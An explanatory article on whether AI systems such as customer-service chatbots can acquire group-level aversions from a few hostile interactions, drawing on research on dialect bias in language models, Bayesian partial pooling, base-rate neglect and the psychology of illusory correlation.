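# Can learning systems acquire group-level grudges from a few bad interactions?

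## What would count as a grudge in a learning system?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, recommendation engines and automated hiring tools are examples, and some keep learning from their users. For example, three users might abuse a phone company's customer-service assistant in one week, swearing at it, threatening it and leaving the lowest possible rating. All three write in the same regional dialect. When a fourth customer politely asks in that dialect how to cancel a contract, the assistant replies with two curt lines, although it gives other customers full instructions and no one told it to treat this customer differently.

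The more exact term for the assistant's grudge is group-level aversion, which means treating people worse than the evidence about their group supports because they share a trait with earlier hostile individuals. The three hostile encounters are adverse interactions, a term that also covers a bad rating or a failed outcome without any rudeness. The dialect is the group marker, which can be any input feature that lets a system tell or guess that a person belongs to a group.

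### Four tests

One curt reply is weak evidence of a group-level grudge. The assistant may have been curt with speakers of this dialect from the start, it may have become curt with everyone after a week of bad interactions, or the reply may have been short by chance. Four tests help distinguish a group-level aversion from these alternatives.

The worse treatment has to be *acquired from experience*: it appears after the adverse interactions and because of them. A before-and-after comparison can show this. Let q be some measure of how well the assistant serves a customer, such as the length or accuracy of its answers, and put the same polite request to it in standard English and in the dialect. Then

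gap = q(standard) − q(dialect),

and the acquired part is the gap after the abuse minus the gap before it. Suppose the answers ran to 210 words in standard English and 200 in dialect before the bad week, and to 205 and 120 after it. The gap has grown from 10 words to 85, so 75 words of it are new. A second copy of the assistant, which meets three equally abusive users of standard English, serves as a control. If that copy turns just as curt with dialect speakers, the abuse mattered but its link with the dialect did not.

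The treatment also has to *extend to members who did nothing*. Wariness towards only the three abusers is a response to them as individuals, whatever they have in common.

To count as a grudge, a system's negative judgement of a group has to go further than the evidence supports. The clearest case is when the groups do not differ at all, which is how *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) defines an inaccurate stereotype. Real groups may differ a little, so how far three bad encounters with a group's members should shift the judgement is a statistical question. If a fourth customer from that group is polite, that is evidence too, and it bears directly on the customer being judged.

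Finally, the treatment has to *outlast the hostile encounter*. This is a matter of degree. An aversion that disappears after two pleasant customers is much weaker than one that survives a hundred.

The tests for a grudge concern what a system does, so a system can meet them without feeling resentment or anything else. Whether such systems have feelings is an open question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself as "highly uncertain" about their moral status, in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation*. A behavioural definition has a drawback, because identical behaviour can hide different learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) points out that two models that answer everyone in Standard English may still have picked up different dialect preferences in training. The study therefore compares the probabilities each model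 assigns to two replies with the same content, one of which matches the user's dialect. A shift in these probabilities is a useful early sign of an aversion, but it counts as one only when somebody gets worse service.

### Where the experience is stored

Most of these systems are large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Experience can be stored in the current conversation, in an external store of saved memories, or in the model's own weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) make much the same division. Where a bad experience is stored largely determines whom it can affect.

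For every reply, the model processes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. Earlier text affects the reply without changing the model. This is called in-context learning, and its effect ends when the conversation does. The phone company's four customers write in separate conversations, so abuse from one cannot affect how the model treats the others through in-context learning. It could if a single conversation covered many people, as when an assistant moderates a group chat or reviews a batch of job applications.

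A saved memory is text that the system keeps outside the model and adds to later conversations. ChatGPT has had one since April 2024. At first it recorded little beyond what users asked it to remember. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also combined material from many past chats into a continually updated profile of the user. People can review a summary of that profile, correct it, or delete parts of it. But the profile draws on one user's own chats and other sources, and is used only for that user. Abuse from three customers could worsen a fourth customer's service through saved memory only if the customers shared a store, such as a common file of "lessons learned" that a company's assistant consults for everyone.

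There is slight evidence that shared stores can pass a bias from one agent (a language model that carries out tasks) to another. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had one agent produce answers under an evaluator that favoured longer ones, stored the results, and let a second agent draw on them. The second agent picked up the preference with an older DeepSeek model but not with two newer models. A bias towards citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The study is small and does not concern hostility, so it supports little more than the possibility that biases spread this way.

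The designer decides how much weight a bad memory gets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Generative Agents simulation retrieves criticism and praise with equal priority if they are equally recent, relevant and important. It also tests a variant that gives negative memories higher importance, to imitate people. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a given memory does harm by comparing an agent with no memories, one with neutral memories and one whose memories reflect a bias such as impatience. The neutral condition is needed because extra text alone can change what an agent does.

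The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output. All users of a model normally share them, so a change made in response to three people can affect everyone. Nobody can delete a sentence from the weights, as they can from a memory file. Remembered information can also influence the weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off.

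### How training changes the weights

Training on examples teaches a model to imitate them. The algorithm gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers do this first with an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet (pre-training), and then with smaller, chosen sets (fine-tuning). If the phone company fine-tuned its assistant on last week's transcripts, and those transcripts showed brief replies to dialect speakers, the model could learn to reply the same way.

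In reinforcement learning, a system's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible response to an input. The system tries a response and receives a *reward*, a number that represents how well things went. The training algorithm then raises the probability of responses that received more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that received less. With language models, the reward usually comes from human judgements of the replies, often through a second model trained to predict those judgements. In user-feedback training, the judgements come from the people who use the system.

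When the three abusive customers leave the lowest rating, the algorithm receives only a numerical reward, which doesn't distinguish between a bad answer, an enraged customer and a phone network outage. The algorithm makes whatever the assistant wrote less probable on similar inputs, and one thing these inputs share is the dialect. If the assistant had written full, patient answers, it could learn to write fewer of them for people who speak that dialect. Whether three ratings among many thousands would have a noticeable effect depends on how the training combines them.

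### Prejudice, caution and justified inference

Language models treat some dialects worse even without bad interactions with their speakers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve model versions texts in African American English and in standardized American English, and asked them to judge the writer. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart had "I am". The prompts never mentioned race, but the models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training on human feedback did not remove the association, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had that training, described African Americans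 in wholly positive terms when asked directly.

Newer models show the same kind of pattern. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities that ten openly available models assigned to favourable and unfavourable adjectives for a would-be tenant, neighbour or roommate, after 260 statements in each of four varieties of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than the American standard in tenant screening and worse as the relationship became more personal. The pattern resembles old human attitudes, and Abdullah and Orji trace it to the pre-training text.

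Part of the prejudice measured in some of these studies may be a reaction to profanity, a problem that matters for any experiment on grudges. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, which came from a collection that Abdullah and Orji also drew on. The people who rewrote the tweets in standard English had made them more formal and had often removed swearing, and in over 10% of pairs the dialect version contained more swear words. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that does not depend on such pairs. Native speakers rated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's replies to everyday messages, and they found the replies to eight non-standard varieties more condescending and more demeaning.

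Bias of this sort is inherited and fails the first test, because the system had it before it dealt with anyone. It can be hard to tell what counts as the system's own experience. The models in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) picked up partisan hostility after fine-tuning on political tweets, but that hostility was between other people and not directed at the models. Transcripts of an assistant's own conversations are different, because the assistant took part in the adverse interactions they record.

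An inherited bias and a newly learned grudge can look identical from outside. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger disparities when a model judged two dialects together than when it judged each alone. A company that changed its test format between the "before" and "after" measurements could therefore mistake an old prejudice for a new aversion. A bias that acts through a system's memory can also be inherited. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), saved user profiles changed the quality of models' answers according to the user's social position, because of bias the models already had.

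Invented groups make it easier to tell a grudge from a prejudice learned in training, because no training text describes them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models hire candidates from four made-up peoples who were all equally likely to succeed. The models came to steer different peoples into different kinds of job. The pattern varied between runs, whereas a prejudice from training should have recurred. On an index where 0 means the same pattern every time, the models averaged 0.52 and human players 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered without writing out its reasoning, so a fixed preference, perhaps for the sound of a name or its place in the list, may have played a part.

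Caution towards one person is also easy to mistake for a grudge against a group. Anthropic lets some Claude models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but the user can start a new one immediately and their other conversations are unaffected. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more persistent case, in which language models played up to 500 rounds of games that reward cooperation, always against the same opponents. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 92% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw the last two rounds and in 21% when it saw the last eighty. Replacing the visible record with an invented, friendly one restored much of the cooperation. This is about as close to a grudge as in-context learning has come, but its target is a known opponent.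 It would pass the second test only if the model also cooperated less with strangers who resembled that opponent.

Some inferences about groups are right. Fleisig and colleagues list "flat", for an apartment, among the distinctive words of British English. An assistant that sees the word and answers with British spelling and rents in pounds has used a group marker in a way that helps the user. The evidence supports that adjustment but not a shorter answer. Similarly, the way the phone company's dialect speakers write may be a good reason to mention the nearest branch, but it is no reason to leave out half the instructions.

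### Markers that nobody states

People rarely say which groups they belong to, but their dialect can reveal it, and Harvey and colleagues observe that every chat is inevitably written in one. The topics people discuss are a less direct marker. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 scripted conversations on three models, with simulated users who asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a stereotype. The models formed assumptions about the user from these topics alone, especially about gender and race. If a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about designing clothes, the model could still come to represent him internally as a woman.

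Researchers disagree about how well this works outside scripted conversations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reported that simple classifiers could predict a user's age, gender, education and class from a model's internal activity, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that classifiers using only surface features of the text do about as well on the same conversations, at 0.92 to 0.98. The high accuracies may therefore reflect clues in the wording, and they cannot establish that the model maintains a representation of its user.

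The results are much weaker with real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a strong recent model, to guess seven traits of the people behind about 7,500 chats. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. When smaller models were asked for salary advice after such a chat, their average figures differed by at most $571 between groups, while individual chats could move the figure by up to $20,000. The chat's topic predicted the advice better than the user's traits did.

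An aversion to a dialect does not depend on this kind of guesswork, because the marker is in the text. A model can connect certain spellings with bad outcomes without any concept of the people who use them. The form of the marker still matters. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two models refused more requests when users stated that they were Black, but almost none when the request was only written in African American English. A profession or nationality may leave little trace in a person's writing, so a system would often have to rely on topics instead. An aversion learned that way would affect anyone who raised the topic, whether or not they belonged to the group, and would miss members who talked about something else.

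## How much should a few bad interactions change a judgement about a group?

A grudge is a judgement harsher than the evidence justifies, so identifying one requires knowing what the evidence does justify. Suppose that 5% of all the phone company's customer interactions are hostile. This is the base rate, the rate to expect before knowing anything about the individual case. Suppose also that the company has had four interactions with people in some small profession, and that two of those interactions were hostile. The raw rate for the profession is 50%, ten times the base rate, but it is based on only four interactions.

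### Combining the group's record with everyone else's

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to combine these two facts. It treats each interaction with the group as an independent event that has the same unknown probability of being hostile, like tosses of a bent coin. The model also needs a *prior*, which states how plausible each value of that probability was before any data about the group came in. A beta distribution, with two parameters a and b, can serve as the prior. As *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains, the parameters work like counts of imagined past cases. Beta(1, 19) amounts to 20 imagined interactions, one of them hostile, so its average is 5%. Real interactions are then simply added to the imagined ones. After h hostile interactions out of n,

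estimate = (a + h) / (a + b + n).

For the small profession this gives (1 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 3/24, or 12.5%.

This is partial pooling, a compromise between a group's own rate and the overall rate, weighted by how much data the group has. Here the group's four interactions carry a sixth of the weight. They more than double the estimate, from 5% to 12.5%, but at that rate seven in eight interactions would still be civil on average. The 12.5% is also a rough figure, with a 95% credible interval of about 3% to 28%, which includes the ordinary 5%.

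Suppose a larger group has 20 hostile interactions out of 400. The company has had ten times as many hostile interactions with this group as with the other, but the estimate is 21/420, or 5%. A system that counted only hostile interactions would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

The estimate for the small group depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and gives an estimate of (2 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 50%. If the prior is worth 200 imagined interactions, the four real ones barely change the estimate.

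| Starting assumption | 2 hostile of 4 | 200 hostile of 400 | 20 hostile of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw rate) | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 5.2% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 12.5% | 47.9% | 5% |
| Beta(10, 190) | 5.9% | 35% | 5% |

Costello (2019) argues in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* that a flat prior is the right choice for someone who knows nothing beyond the sample. So people reason correctly, in his view, when they judge a small group's rate to be closer to 50% than a large group's, as they did in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment. This argument doesn't apply to the phone company's assistant, because the company already knows that hostility is rare. With a flat prior, the assistant would expect half the members of any group it had never met to be hostile, and after four pleasant conversations with a group it would still expect one in six to be.

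Partial pooling also tends to predict better than raw rates. A tutorial for the statistics program Stan applies it to the records of 18 baseball players from their first 45 turns at bat in 1970. The best of them, Roberto Clemente, had a hit in 40% of his turns, and partial pooling lowered the estimate of his ability to 32%. He hit 35% over the rest of the season. Partial pooling raised the estimate for the worst player, Max Alvis, from 16% to 22%, and he then hit 20%.

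### A thousand small groups

A company with millions of users has thousands of small groups, and chance alone will make some look bad. If a group's true rate of hostile interactions is 5%, the probability that four interactions include no hostile one is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The probability of exactly one is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 17.1%, which leaves 1.4% for two or more. Among 1,000 groups that have four interactions each and are no more hostile than anyone else, about 14 will therefore have a raw rate of 50% or higher.

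Anyone who looks for the worst groups will find these 14, and each will look convincing by itself. The problem arises because each group has so few interactions. If the same 4,000 interactions came from ten groups of 400, the chance that any particular group reached even 10% would be less than one in 10,000.

A Beta(1, 19) prior reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Each of the 14 groups still gets an estimated rate of at least 12.5%, because the prior builds in some real variation between groups. The company can check its own records to see whether groups vary that much. If they do, about 24 in 1,000 would show two or more hostile interactions out of four. A count near 14 would suggest that the groups hardly differ and that a much stronger prior is appropriate.

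A hierarchical model does this automatically. It uses data from all the groups to estimate how much they vary, and the less they vary, the more it pulls each group's estimate towards the average. It needs many groups to do this well. With the 18 players in Stan's example, the prior could plausibly have carried as much weight as anywhere from about 25 to 225 imagined turns at bat, compared with each player's 45 real ones.

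### Two shares that are easy to confuse

A group can also get a bad name because people mix up two different shares. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and 3% of hostile users, with overall hostility still at 5%. Out of 10,000 users, 500 are hostile and 15 of those belong to the group. The group has 100 members. So 15% of its members are hostile and 85% are not. As a formula, Bayes' rule gives

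P(hostile | group) = P(group | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(group) = 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.15.

The vertical bar means "given". Although the group is three times as hostile as the average, judging its members to be typically hostile would be wrong about most of them. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) gives the harmless parallel of red hair, which seems typical of people of Irish descent because it is rare elsewhere, at under 2% of people worldwide. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it.

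The same confusion makes a large, ordinary group look dangerous. If 90% of customers write in standard English, and so do 90% of the hostile ones, then most abusive messages will be in standard English, even if only 5% of the customers who write in it are hostile. Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that a sound judgement has to correct for two base rates, how common the outcome is and how common the cue is. Without the second correction, a common cue looks more predictive than it is. This mistake is easy to make with a file that contains only complaints, because the file leaves out the members of each group who never caused trouble.

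Psychologists call it *base-rate neglect* when people give too little weight to how common an outcome is. In a classic experiment from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches and estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful man with no interest in politics, who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

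The proportion of engineers should have affected the estimates a great deal. For any sketch, the odds that the man is an engineer are (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, times as high when engineers make up 70% of the group as when they make up 30%. If the probability is 50% in the group with fewer engineers, it should be about 84% in the other. The average estimates were 50% and 55%.

When Kahneman and Tversky gave people no sketch, the two groups' estimates were correct, at 30% and 70%, so people had the base rates and could use them. But a sketch of a man called Dick, written to reveal nothing about his job, led both groups to neglect the base rate and give a median estimate of 50%.

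In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students ranked nine fields of study by how likely a tidy, unsociable student called Tom W. was to be in each. More than 95% ranked computer science above the combined field of humanities and education, although other participants had estimated that the combined field had about three times as many students. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each field, and of −0.65 with the fields' estimated sizes.

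### How general the neglect is

The main objection is that people do much better when the problem is given in *natural frequencies*, whole-number counts such as "15 out of 100". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a screening problem in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Many people, including doctors, conclude that a woman who tests positive probably has cancer. Expressed as counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, about 7%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that this format substantially raises accuracy, a result that *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* credits with starting decades of research.

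The objection limits the original finding but doesn't overturn it. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynecologists failed a breast cancer problem. Natural frequencies may also work less well for some problems. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) tested odds as an alternative for cases where one test follows another. Judging a customer first by group and then by conduct is sequential in the same way.

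Newer experiments find that people make some use of base rates. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, reran the engineers problem with 2,058 Americans and found that estimates responded to the mix of engineers and lawyers. They reran 11 classic experiments that compared separate groups of people, and this was the only one whose published result they failed to reproduce. A group's average can also hide two kinds of people. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, used a much wider range of problems and found that one set of participants ignored the base rate almost entirely, while another took almost full account of it.

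### Base rates in language models

Language models have improved quickly on questions of this kind. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base rates. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally.

Some models make the opposite mistake to Kahneman and Tversky's participants. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models answered the engineers problem while role-playing survey respondents. All six gave lower probabilities when there were 30 engineers than when there were 70, but three often repeated the stated base rate without using the sketch. An assistant that did this would judge a polite customer entirely by the group's record.

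*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. In at least 99% of trials, the models also estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which allows for no exceptions.

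Good results on familiar problems do not always carry over to unfamiliar ones. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that eight models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and that accuracy fell by over 20% when a well-known problem was disguised. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 come close to Bayesian updating but deviate from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt tells them to follow it.

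These tests pose an explicit question, but an assistant that learns from customer ratings is never asked "What share of this group is hostile?" Even a model that could answer perfectly might acquire a habit that contradicts its answer. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* makes this worry more concrete. It reports that in a recommendation task, models without specific training often used simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of inferring the particular user's preferences. Training them to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions improved their recommendations, and the improvement carried over to other tasks.

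### When it makes sense to generalise

If groups differ, an estimate that takes some account of group membership will on average be more accurate than one that ignores it. The gain is largest when little is known about the individual, and it shrinks quickly as evidence about that individual accumulates.

In the example of the three abusive dialect speakers, the Beta(1, 19) prior and three hostile interactions out of three put the estimate for the next dialect speaker at 4/23, about 17%. The fourth customer then opens with a courteous request. If such an opening is ten times as common among customers who stay civil as among those who turn hostile, the odds of hostility fall from 4:19 to 0.4:19, or a probability of about 2%. The courteous request therefore outweighs the three hostile interactions and brings the estimate below the 5% for customers in general.

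Many people object to acting on a generalisation even when it is statistically sound. Vitali and Banaji asked their two models to judge a person who had reached the same conclusion about the doctor and the nurse as the models had. The models condemned that person more strongly than human participants had in an earlier study. Bayes' rule cannot settle whether that reaction is hypocrisy or a reasonable wish not to see people treated as averages. That question matters less for the phone company, because even a 17% risk of abuse would be a poor reason for a curt reply. A curt reply would underserve the other 83%, and little is lost by giving a full answer to someone who turns out to be rude.

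The answer also depends on where the prior comes from. The company can estimate it from its records, but a language model's prior comes from its training text. *MoBayes* (2026) describes the effect in medicine, where a model working alone favoured diseases that medical texts mention often and did badly on rare ones. A model like those Hofmann and colleagues tested, which starts with a negative prior about a dialect's speakers, could update correctly on new evidence and still reach an unfair estimate.

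A person or the learning system also has to choose the groups. The fourth customer is a dialect speaker, but may also be a pensioner, a new subscriber and one of the people who lost their connection on Monday. If the three abusive customers all wrote during Monday's outage, when 40% of all customers were hostile, their abuse is much less surprising and may have had nothing to do with their dialect.

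The model's assumption that interactions are independent also matters. If the three abusive conversations came from one person with three accounts, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Counting them as one would lower the phone company's estimate for the dialect from 17% to 2/21, or 9.5%. Grouping also affects how language models weigh evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) kept the content of the records fixed and changed only which ones counted as a single contribution. Wrongly splitting a contribution into several added between 10 and 33 percentage points to its effect, and wrongly merging separate ones removed between 9 and 32.

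## Why do people judge a group by a few bad encounters?

People who see the same share of bad behaviour in two groups often think worse of the smaller group. Hamilton and Gifford demonstrated this in 1976, and psychologists still use their experiment to study how a stereotype can form when the groups behave equally well. Participants read 39 short statements, each about something a member of "group A" or "group B" had done. Of the 26 statements about group A, 18 described good behaviour and 8 described bad. Of the 13 about group B, 9 were good and 4 were bad, so good behaviour made up 69% of the statements about each group.

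Costello and Watts calculated from the original data that the participants put the share of good behaviour at 66% for group A and 56% for group B. The participants therefore thought that 44% of group B's behaviour was bad, when the true figure was 31%. This is an illusory correlation, in which people perceive a link between two things when the data contain none. In experiments of this type, people also rate group B's character less favourably, and when they see one of group A's bad acts again, they often attribute it to group B.

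In a second experiment, Hamilton and Gifford made bad behaviour common and good behaviour rare. Participants then linked good behaviour with the smaller group, so a general hostility to minorities cannot explain the result. In both experiments, participants linked the smaller group with the rarer behaviour. Other researchers have found the same effect with coloured shapes and with marks on coins. The effect matters for social groups because bad behaviour is usually rarer than good behaviour. Among the phone company's customers, for example, rude people and people who write in dialect are both in the minority.

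The effect is common but does not always appear. In *Illusory correlations revisited* (Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder, 2011), 24 people read such statements. On average, they estimated that 44% of the large group's behaviour was bad and 46% of the small group's, a difference that chance could easily produce. The groups' names may also matter. Berndsen and colleagues found the illusion more often when the groups were called "group A" and "group B" than when they were students who had graduated in 1993 and 1994, perhaps because bare letters lead people to look for a difference.

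### Rare events that stand out

Hamilton and Gifford's own explanation is that bad acts by group B members stand out because they are rare. Group B and bad behaviour are both uncommon, so the two together are the rarest combination, at 4 statements out of 39. People notice these acts more and recall them more easily when they judge the group, and they mistake that ease of recall for frequency.

Some evidence fits this explanation well. In a study by Hamilton and colleagues, people asked to write down what they remembered recalled more of group B's bad acts than of any other kind. Stroessner, Hamilton and Mackie found that people also spent the longest reading them. *Illusory correlation in the perception of group attitudes* reports a similar effect with opinions in a large and a small town, which was stronger among people who held the minority opinion themselves. In *Illusory Correlation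 in the Perception of Individuals and Groups*, Sanbonmatsu, Sherman and Hamilton (1987) drew participants' attention to one of the targets. Participants linked that target more strongly with rare behaviour if it was a group, but with common behaviour if it was an individual. People may therefore treat a vivid bad act differently when judging a group than when judging a person.

In such memory tests, people guess when they have forgotten. Someone who correctly says that a bad act came from group B may remember it, or may already think badly of group B and guess accordingly. To distinguish memory from guessing, researchers mix the original statements with new ones and ask which are old and which group each old one described. They then use a statistical model of the errors to estimate how often people recognised a statement, how often they remembered its group, and which group they tended to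 guess. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) reviews experiments that used this method. In those experiments, people's guesses were biased, but they showed no special memory for group B's bad acts.

Van Rooy and colleagues described four groups to participants, using 24, 12, 6 and 2 statements. A third of the statements about the three larger groups were bad, but both statements about the smallest group were good. Participants still estimated that 38% of the smallest group's behaviour was bad. They can't have given that estimate because a bad act by its members stood out in memory, since they had read about none.

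### Less information about the smaller group

Fiedler's explanation needs no special memory for anything. People learn imperfectly, and they learn less about group B because they see fewer examples. Random errors push an estimated share towards 50%, and they push it further when there are more of them. If people misremember a behaviour as its opposite with probability d, the share of good behaviour they end up with is

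remembered share = (1 − 2d) × true share + d.

If the true share is 69%, misremembering one act in ten gives an estimate of 65%, and misremembering three in ten gives 58%. These figures are close to the judgements in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment. The same error rate for both groups would have lowered both judgements equally, so the explanation works only if people learned about group B much less accurately than about group A.

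Several findings support Fiedler. When he and Armbruster split groups into smaller subgroups, the illusion became stronger, as expected if each subgroup supplies less information. Eder and colleagues had 66 people guess which group each act came from and then estimate how much of each group's behaviour was bad. The true figure was 33% for both groups. Half of the participants also tapped a mouse button whenever they heard a beep, which used up some of their working memory (the capacity to hold and process information at the same time). They estimated 57% for the small group and 33% for the large one, while the others estimated 51% and 41%.

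Smith proposed a variant in which the mistake comes from how people combine their memories. Group A has ten more good acts than bad ones (18 − 8), while group B has only five more (9 − 4). A person who judges the groups by these differences will prefer group A, even with a perfect memory. McGarty and colleagues argue that this is a real difference, which people then exaggerate because they expect the two groups to differ. Group A has done more good in total, but its next member is no more likely to behave well than the next member of group B. The phone company could make this mistake by keeping a running total of good ratings minus bad ones for each group of customers, instead of an average.

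### Putting the rare with the rare

People can also infer a link between a group and a behaviour just from how common each is overall. If group A is common and good behaviour is common, they assume that the two go together, and they also link the smaller group with the rarer bad behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues call this a *pseudocontingency*. The overall frequencies don't determine how often a particular group behaves in a particular way.

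In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, another 24 people saw 48 acts one at a time, guessed whether each came from group A or group B, and then learned the answer. They earned three euro cents for each correct guess. Group A did 75% of the good acts and 75% of the bad ones, but participants assigned it 76% of the good acts and only 56% of the bad ones. The bias was already there in the first 12 guesses, when they assigned group A 71% of the good acts and 42% of the bad ones. At that point, most people had seen at most one bad act by group B. The bias also appeared in a further experiment where participants never learned the right answers.

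People can make this kind of inference even when the evidence contradicts it. For example, a large group might perform 12 good acts and 12 bad ones, while a small group performs 12 good acts and no bad ones. The small group behaves better, but bad acts are rarer than good ones overall. Bott cites experiments with patterns like this in which people still associated the rarer behaviour with the smaller group. In Bott's own experiments, though, people were misled much less when they searched for information themselves.

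If people work out the link by guessing, they may make it only when asked for a judgement. Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues tested this in four large studies, reported in *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*. The first two analysed data from almost 3,000 people. Participants read 36 statements about two invented groups, the Niffians and the Laapians. The illusion appeared when they rated the groups openly, but not in quick tasks designed to capture automatic reactions, such as sorting names and words as fast as possible. A false belief stored while reading should have affected both. Still, a null result on the quick tasks is weaker evidence than a positive one, and an earlier study by Carraro and colleagues did find an effect with the sorting task.

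### Learning what makes the second group different

Kruschke's attention theory comes from research on how people learn categories. Its main evidence is the *inverse base-rate effect*, which Medin and Edelson discovered in 1988. Participants learned to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms. A common disease might always cause a rash and a headache, and a rare one a rash and a stomach ache. Participants saw three cases of the common disease for every case of the rare one. They were then shown a patient with a headache and a stomach ache but no rash. Each of these symptoms had occurred with only one disease, so the base rate favoured the common disease, but most participants chose the rare one.

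Kruschke attributes this to the order in which people learn the diseases. They see the common disease more often, so they learn it first and associate it with both the rash and the headache. When the rare disease appears, the rash is misleading because they already associate it with the common one. They shift their attention to the stomach ache, which occurs only with the rare disease, and form an especially strong link between the two. The headache never gets that much attention, because people learned to predict the common disease from the headache and the rash together.

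The same process could produce a prejudice. People first learn that group A behaves well. When they turn to group B, its good behaviour doesn't distinguish it from group A, so they attend to its bad behaviour. *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation* (Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, 2009) tested this in five experiments. The first replaced diseases with invented groups and symptoms with character traits. When a new person had both the large group's distinctive trait and the small group's, participants put that person in the small group 51% of the time and in the large one 35%. When a new person had only the trait that every member of both groups shared, they chose the large group 59% of the time and the small one 27%. If the shared trait is a good one, such as honesty, people credit it to the large group.

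A second experiment replaced good and bad with two unrelated traits. For some participants, group A had 16 intelligent members and 8 friendly ones, and group B had 8 and 4. On a ten-point scale, participants rated group B higher on the rarer trait (6.4 against 5.8) and group A higher on the more common trait (7.4 against 6.9). Better memory for group B's rare trait cannot explain why group A was rated higher on the common one. Explanations that rely on the difference between the numbers of good and bad acts don't fit easily either, because subtracting the number of friendly people from the number of intelligent people makes little sense.

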